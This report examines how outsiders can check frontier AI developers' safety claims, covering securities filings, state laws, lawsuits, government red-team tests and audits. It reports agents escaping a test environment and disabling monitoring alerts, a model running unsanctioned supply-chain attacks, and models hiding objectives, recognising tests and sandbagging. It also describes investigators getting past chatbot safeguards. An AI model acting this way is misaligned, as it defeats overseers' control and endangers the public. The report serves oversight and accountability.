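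California has filled part of the gap with a law known as SB 53. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds the same evidence may have to rely on general employment law. They also don't cover disclosures to journalists.

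From August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive was due to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill would protect workers who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations and would stop employers from making them waive those rights.

None of these measures pays whistleblowers, although Dyck and colleagues found that money made people considerably more likely to expose a fraud. An employee who shows that a company misled investors about safety could receive an award from the SEC, which can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in large cases. In New York City, Menin has proposed a similar bill, Introduction 2605, which would give whistleblowers part of the fines or penalties that AI companies pay for breaking the law. An employee who exposed a dangerous but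 legal decision would receive nothing under the bill. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin has also invited current and former employees to come forward confidentially.

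## Disclosures required by law

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually an S-1, with the SEC. The statement must describe the company's business, finances, legal disputes and executives' pay, include audited accounts, and explain the main factors that make the investment risky. Anyone can read the public version on the SEC's website. The company has less freedom in this filing than at a hearing, where it can often choose its witness, and outsiders don't have to rely on a former employee choosing to speak.

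Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought a company's shares can sue if its registration statement (such as an S-1) was false on an important point, or left out something it needed to avoid misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, so even an honest mistake, which would not be perjury in sworn testimony, can cost the company up to the price they paid for the shares. This gives a developer more reason to check a safety claim before putting it in an S-1 than in a blog post.

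### What counts as a false statement to investors

Investors can sue only over facts that are material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it held that whether a possible future event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company.

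This test protects investors, so it gives little weight to harm to other people. California law, for example, treats an AI incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe. Anthropic's share sale valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, so paying for $1 billion in damage would cost it less than 0.1% of its value. Lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers could make the risk material, but danger to the public alone does not. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the company for saying little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

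Courts also dismiss lawsuits over puffery, meaning praise or reassurance too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit over a health insurer's general statements about its integrity and compliance policies. A court would probably treat "We are deeply committed to safety" the same way, but not "We tested every model for biological risks before release", because that statement is either true or false.

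A forward-looking statement is a prediction, plan or goal. Since 1995, US law has protected listed companies from many private lawsuits over such statements if the statements come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. This protection does not cover statements made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, although courts may still take clear warnings into account.

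Many safety claims are opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low". The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Likewise, a developer that told investors its safeguards were adequate could be liable if it had never tested them. The rule helps outsiders because it covers the basis for an opinion, which they often can't see.

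### What Anthropic has filed and OpenAI has not

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1, which the SEC's staff can review before the public sees it. OpenAI announced a confidential filing a week later, explaining that it expected the news to leak (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*).

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. OpenAI has not published one. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" while concerns about AI safety were so prominent. If OpenAI does go public, readers should also get its earlier drafts, because a company must publish its S-1 and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO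 Preview*. Outsiders can compare these drafts to see which safety statements changed after the SEC's staff reviewed them.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its IPO filing to risk factors. SpaceX, which also develops AI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them, Ortutay (2026) noted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also warned that models could "resist shutdown" and that errors passed from one model to the next could be hard to detect.

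The number of pages is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public routinely list many risks. Warnings help a company defend itself if investors later sue. A developer with safe models therefore has nearly as much reason to include them as one with dangerous models, so the likelihood ratio of a general warning is close to 1.

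Statements about what has already happened are more informative. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company added that its ability to measure how well its models follow human intentions "may decline as a result". It also disclosed that its models increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. These disclosures give readers a reason to put less weight on reassuring test results in the system cards. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another disclosure, that some capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

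A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for allegedly warning of security problems in general terms while knowing about a flaw in its Google+ social network. Alphabet denied wrongdoing and later settled for $350 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents among its examples of what autonomous AI can do, which avoided at least the plainest form of this problem.

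The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had still played down the danger "quite a lot". He objected that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and understated Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He may be right about the tone, but someone who expects a catastrophe will find almost any prospectus too calm. The November amendment is better evidence that securities law can draw out important facts, because in it Anthropic disclosed that it had met its policy's threshold for AI research.

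A warning is more credible if it might deter investors, but repeating its warnings to them doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and that they rose 17% on the first day. Nobody can tell what the price would have been without the warnings. But if Anthropic expected investors to disregard them, it sacrificed little by including them.

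Now that Anthropic is listed, it must also file quarterly and annual reports. It has to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. That rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so it may not apply when a developer's agents break into someone else's systems.

### The SEC's cases over false AI claims

The SEC has acted against several companies for false claims about AI, though the best-known cases are about companies exaggerating what their technology could do.

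| Company | Claim | What the SEC alleged or found | How it came out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" | It had not used the data in this way | SEC examiners asked in 2021, and Delphia admitted it | $225,000 penalty in March 2024 |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its drive-through system removed the need for people to take orders | Most orders needed human help | Presto disclosed the extent of the help in late 2023, after the SEC had begun investigating | Order in January 2025, with no fine |
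| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed customers' purchases | Contractors completed them by hand | The Information, a technology news site, reported on the manual work in 2022 | SEC suit and criminal charges against the founder in April 2025 |

Delphia and Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The accusations against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, were unproven when the authorities filed them. A second investment adviser, Global Predictions, settled on the same day as Delphia and paid $175,000, partly for calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

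In the three cases in the table, investigators could compare the claim with a simple fact, such as who was taking the orders. An SEC examiner could check a frontier developer's claim that it had run a particular test in the same way. The examiner would find it much harder to show that "the risk is low" was false, since experts with full access can disagree about it.

The cases also took years. Delphia began making its claims in 2019 and was still making some of them in 2023, two years after admitting to examiners that it had not used the data. Presto began making misleading statements in 2021, more than three years before the SEC's order.

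### Laws written for frontier AI

AI developers are subject to securities law because they raise money, and to a newer group of laws because of the models they build. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026.

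| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must produce | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and notice of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | A safety framework and notice of safety incidents within 72 hours | Technical documentation, and for the most capable models, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents |
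| What the public sees | The framework and model reports, with redactions | The framework, with redactions | A summary of the training data, but little of the safety evidence |
| What only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of risks from models in internal use | Incident reports | Documentation and, if the Commission demands it, access to the model itself |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

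The two American laws place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require annual audits from 2028. An audit could establish whether a developer has done what its framework says, which published documents don't show. How far an audit can be trusted will depend on what the auditors can see and who chooses them, as the experiment in Gujarat showed.

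SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer can publish a wrong conclusion without breaking the law. In the EU, the Commission can fine developers that answer its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

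The penalties differ greatly. Anthropic had about $35 billion in revenue in the year to September 2026, according to thezvi. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every 15 minutes at that rate. A fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $1 billion. A California court could find many violations, and a finding would also hurt a developer's reputation, but a $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain a great deal from an early release.

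These laws make a developer's silence easier to interpret. Before SB 53, a large developer that published nothing about a model's catastrophic risks might not have assessed them. Large developers must now publish a summary of their assessments with each new frontier model, so a missing summary may be a violation. But they still choose most of the tests and can redact the summary to protect trade secrets or security.

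### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The first prominent dispute over this duty began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required.

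*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described these as special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had given this interpretation in the system card it released with the model.

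| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the framework requires the safeguards | The model is High for cybersecurity | The model is High for cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy |
| Facts needed to check compliance | OpenAI's rating of the model, and whether the safeguards were in place | The same facts, and whether the model has long-range autonomy |
| What outsiders could see | OpenAI had published the rating, and the safeguards did not appear to be in place | OpenAI had also concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy |
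| Conclusion | OpenAI probably broke its framework | OpenAI complied, if its conclusion about autonomy was right |

OpenAI based its conclusion on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

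Better tests alone would not resolve the dispute, because someone would still have to decide what the framework's words mean. Suppose outsiders learned for certain that the safeguards were missing and that the model had no long-range autonomy. OpenAI would have broken its framework under the Midas Project's reading but not under OpenAI's. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

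OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Its explanation may be sincere, because people who write a rule often don't notice a second meaning until they have to apply the rule. But OpenAI published the narrower reading with the model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards. It could have avoided much of the suspicion by clarifying the framework before it had a model to release, as the Midas Project argued it should have.

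In contract disputes, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. Nobody yet knows whether a California court would treat a safety framework this way. If courts instead interpret ambiguous terms in the developer's favor, SB 53 could reward vagueness, since a developer that makes few clear promises has few to violate. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law already required little because developers choose their own plans and can change them.

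California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and private groups cannot sue under it. His office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone, which makes fraud easier to prove than perjury.

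Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. He calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. Against them, he sets these allegations:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards from its public models when training and experimenting with new ones, although it knew that the models could behave destructively and deceptively.
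- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from the test environment and were misusing other people's systems.
- By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.
- OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounted.

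Bonta's office also counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, a number the office says OpenAI has admitted.

The state is seeking civil penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The Associated Press reported that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state calls risky.

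OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office.

No court has tested the allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* points out. Bonta makes them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that he believes them but doesn't claim to know them firsthand. Several of his points come from OpenAI's own publications, so a reader who has already considered those publications should not count them as additional evidence.

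The allegation about constant oversight is specific enough to check against logs, which would record when alerts appeared, whether anyone was watching and what that person did. To judge whether the assurance was deceptive, a court would also need its exact wording and date, because OpenAI might have promised only that it had controls, not that they would always work. Pusateri's point about other labs doesn't answer this allegation, because a company can misdescribe how it is handling a problem even if the whole industry has that problem.

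The suit could also make developers less willing to publish bad news, because Bonta is using OpenAI's later reports on its monitoring as evidence against the company. Courts could limit this effect by distinguishing a company's earlier reassurances from its later admissions, and by considering candour when setting penalties.

### Florida and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable, including to families, while knowing it was dangerous, and that some advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties and changes to how OpenAI handles children's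 data. In October, responding to lawsuits from several states about ChatGPT, OpenAI said that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the product.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and can sue them for deceptive claims. It usually keeps what it collects confidential, so outsiders may learn little unless it brings a case or announces a settlement.

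### What legal process can reach, and when

Readers can compare a safety claim only with public information, but a state or private plaintiff in a lawsuit can demand emails, test logs and drafts, then question the people who wrote them. This is often the only way to learn what a company knew when it made a statement.

Companies can resist, however. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company has not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported the state's complaint that OpenAI had sent mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, which is hard to reconcile with this account, but outsiders would need to see the correspondence to judge between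 them. OpenAI must know more about the incidents than it has published, so its silence deserves some suspicion. But a company that expects to be sued has a legal reason to say little, whether the missing facts are good or bad for it.

If the case continues, a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and penalise it for refusing. Much of the material may remain confidential, because courts often let companies protect trade secrets and security details. A settlement before trial could also leave the evidence unpublished.

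California sued about four months after the attack, which is fast for this kind of case, but a judgment could take years. The models involved will probably be obsolete by then, though a ruling could still punish the company, compensate people and set rules for later models.

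## Tests and measurements made from outside

Outsiders can check some claims without waiting for a court, by testing a model themselves or by measuring something the company cannot easily hide, such as the size of a data centre.

### What a positive or negative result proves

If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they have shown that it is capable of it, unless the model had memorised the answer or cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

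When a test finds no sign of an ability, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks it if the test would probably have revealed it. For a reader who starts out 50% sure that the model has the ability, finding nothing lowers that belief to 9% if the test would reveal the ability nine times in ten, but only to 33% if it would reveal it half the time.

Skilled testers can also misjudge what they have found. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws but at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. They later combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. If they had stopped at that first judgment, they would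 have given a false reassurance in good faith.

A single failure proves that a safeguard is imperfect, but passing a test shows only that it withstood the attacks testers tried. According to Kumari, Anthropic warned in a paper from 13 November that a model may refuse a request at first but comply after several follow-up questions. The company therefore fails a model that gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation.

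A high pass rate can also be less reassuring than it looks, because even a small failure rate adds up over many attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an automated test, up from 96.23%. These attacks hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, Astra would have an 81% chance of resisting 100 in a row, compared with 2% at the older rate, but only a 12% chance of resisting 1,000 in a row.

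### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government work for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. Their report, dated 16 October, became public on 18 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the investigators chose the four platforms using survey and web-traffic data. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid.

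All four platforms resisted to some degree, for example by refusing requests or removing information. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. After research, site visits and consultations with experts, they judged the resulting plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that the plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event.

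GAO showed that a determined user could get past the safeguards on all four platforms. It had already written in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. In an earlier exercise, AISI collected 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, and every model proved vulnerable, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail. GAO's more useful finding is that its investigators needed little time, though it cautioned that this could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

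It is harder to tell how much the chatbots helped. GAO wrote that the details "were not novel" and that many were on the internet, but that AI had completed in hours plans that "could have taken weeks or months", as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reported Anthropic's objection that GAO had not measured what people could do without AI, so it could not measure uplift, the extra ability a user gets from the tool. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. Anthropic is right, and GAO's "weeks or months" is a judgement, not a measurement. To measure uplift, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to work with or without a chatbot, then compare the results.

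OpenAI argued that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added from outside sources and their own experience. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI said the paid American accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses on Astra, a newer model, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this. The test was also easy for Astra, because the investigators had chosen their requests to get past an older model, while someone attacking Astra would adapt to its answers.

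GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and did not allow comparisons between platforms. To avoid helping attackers, GAO also withheld the prompts and did not identify which platform gave which answers. This precaution is sensible, but it means readers have to trust GAO's account. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

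In late 2025, a campaign group tested how often individual chatbots discouraged violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that Claude did so in 76% of cases, while the average across all the chatbots was 12%. Such rates can help readers compare products, but they depend on the prompts the group chose.

GAO's tests revealed less about the companies' monitoring. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

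### A British test that qualified OpenAI's claim

OpenAI stated in Astra's system card that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence was a simulation based on 54,218 of the company's own coding tasks. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's monitors raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra (0.06% of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.13%).

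On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

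Both results can be right, because a model can behave better in ordinary work and worse in one kind of hacking exercise. AISI's figure shows an important exception to OpenAI's general claim about scope, though it is not the rate customers should expect, since they use Astra with the filters on. OpenAI had added a similar caution to the system card on 9 September, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

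*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on developers' goodwill for this work because it cannot legally compel them to share models. Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1 with any organisation outside the United States before release. Later in September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October, a British minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

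GAO could run its tests without the companies' permission, but only on products they were already selling. A tester invited by an AI developer can try a model before release and with its filters off, although the developer then knows about the test in advance and can prepare for it.

### How the same model scored 63% and 100%

Test conditions can also change a score even when the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When it launched Astra, OpenAI said the model "saturates" the test, meaning that its score could hardly go higher. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day under different conditions, 62.7% and 99.9%.

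The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, and the foundation treats that score as the one to use when comparing developers. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's statement was true of Astra with those features, but a reader who compared the 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would overestimate Astra's lead.

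ARC-AGI-3 measures capability, so neither score indicates whether Astra is safe. But the gap between the scores matters for reading tests of dangerous abilities, where a developer benefits from a low score. A weak harness can make a dangerous model look harmless, and an attacker can choose a better one. AISI has also found that models' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power. When a model scores below a danger threshold, readers should ask which tools and how much computing power the testers gave it.

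### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Official tests can give the wrong answer even when testers measure everything correctly. For example, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed when American regulators tested new diesel cars mainly in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on public roads, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. The results, published in May 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit in most driving. The BMW's results made it unlikely that the instruments were faulty or the standard impossible to meet, but the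 researchers could not tell from the road tests why the Volkswagens polluted so much.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars to update their software. Californian regulators then tested the updated cars and found little improvement. Regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it gave a proper explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to detect official tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency wrote in its notice of violation that the software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

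The independent tests exposed the discrepancy, but the explanation came only after another 16 months and the threat of lost sales. AI developers are under less pressure because they generally do not need a regulator's approval to release a model.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect tests, but a model can learn to recognise them without anyone intending it, for example because test scenarios are often tidier than real work.

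Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds, drawn from 61 datasets. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

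Models have improved greatly since then, and developers still report the problem, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2. OpenAI checks whether Astra's written reasoning discusses how the model will be graded or monitored. Such checks can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without writing this down. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol did, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

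A model's ability to recognise tests distorts the results only if the model behaves differently in real use. For example, a hypothetical model might recognise 80% of tests and always behave well in those, but misbehave 5% of the time when it thinks a situation is real. It would misbehave in 1% of tests. If it mistook 10% of real work for a test, it would misbehave in 4.5% of real cases. Running more of the same tests would give a more precise estimate of the 1%, but would not show testers the higher rate in real use.

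Testers may also fail to notice when a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at AISI and other organisations had one team train some models to hide their abilities and a second team try to identify those models. The second team could not reliably tell them from the others, even though it knew that some might be sandbagging.

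Outsiders can make tests harder to recognise by writing requests that look like a customer's, as GAO's investigators did. The closest equivalent to the Volkswagen road test would be comparing a model's test results with records of its real use. Developers hold those records, so outsiders would usually need [access inside the company]().

### Measuring data centres from above

Outsiders can estimate the size of AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this using satellite images, building permits and company statements. In September 2026 it ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts.

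Researchers can estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. If an image showed 500 cooling units that could each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, the site could support about 750 megawatts of computing, or 600 if a fifth of the units were spares. Generator permits can provide a separate check. Researchers can then use the power estimate to estimate the number of chips. If each chip and its supporting equipment used 2 kilowatts, 946 megawatts would power about 470,000 chips.

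Outsiders can use such estimates to check a developer's claims about how much computing power it has or how quickly it is building more. The estimates reveal much less about what the chips are doing. When a developer announces that it has paused training, as OpenAI did in September, its data centres may stay just as busy serving customers. Satellite images also can't show whether a company tested a model, what the tests found or whether its monitors work.

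### Checking which model is running

A test result applies only to the version tested, so outsiders may want to know whether customers are getting the same one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check this from a model's answers. They repeatedly sent the same prompts to an online service and to a reference copy of the model, then compared how often different answers appeared. Of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published versions. A difference might be harmless, since some services compress models to save money, but test results for the original may not apply to the service's version.

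Outsiders can compare a hosted version of Llama with a reference copy because Meta published the model itself. They have no reference copy of Astra or Claude, but an evaluator who saved answers from one of these models before its release could compare them with the public product's answers. The comparison could reveal an unannounced change, but not whether the change made the model more dangerous.

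Cryptography can provide stronger evidence. A developer can publish a hash of a model, a short code calculated from the numbers that make up the model. Changing any of those numbers would almost certainly change the hash, so an evaluator with access to the model could recalculate the hash to confirm that it was testing the same version. A developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular answer came from the model with that hash, while keeping the model secret. These proofs are slow. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. A developer could realistically prove only a sample of its answers this way.

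In hardware attestation, a secure part of a processor records which software the machine has loaded and signs the record with a secret key. Outsiders can check the signature, but they have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has stolen the key. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack is a particular problem for checking AI developers, because the company being checked may own the server or rent it from a partner.

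These techniques can help confirm a claim such as "we tested the version that we released" or "this monitoring software is running on these machines". They can't show that no other machines are running without the software, that the software catches dangerous behaviour, that the company chose a good test, or that the risk from a model is low.

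## Reviewers with access inside the company

Outside tests can't show what a developer rewarded a model for during training, whether anyone read the monitoring alerts, or why managers approved a release. A reviewer with access inside the company can investigate all three, but the public usually sees only the reviewer's conclusions. How far to rely on those conclusions depends on what the reviewer saw and how much control the company had over the review.

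### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing audits. At each higher level, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, which they test by sending it prompts, with some filters off; a few internal documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; gaps between written policy and practice; anything the company hides |
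| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Some of the models' internals; samples of training logs; records of safety decisions; interviews with staff in several departments | Problems in systems they did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
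| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all the company's computers; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

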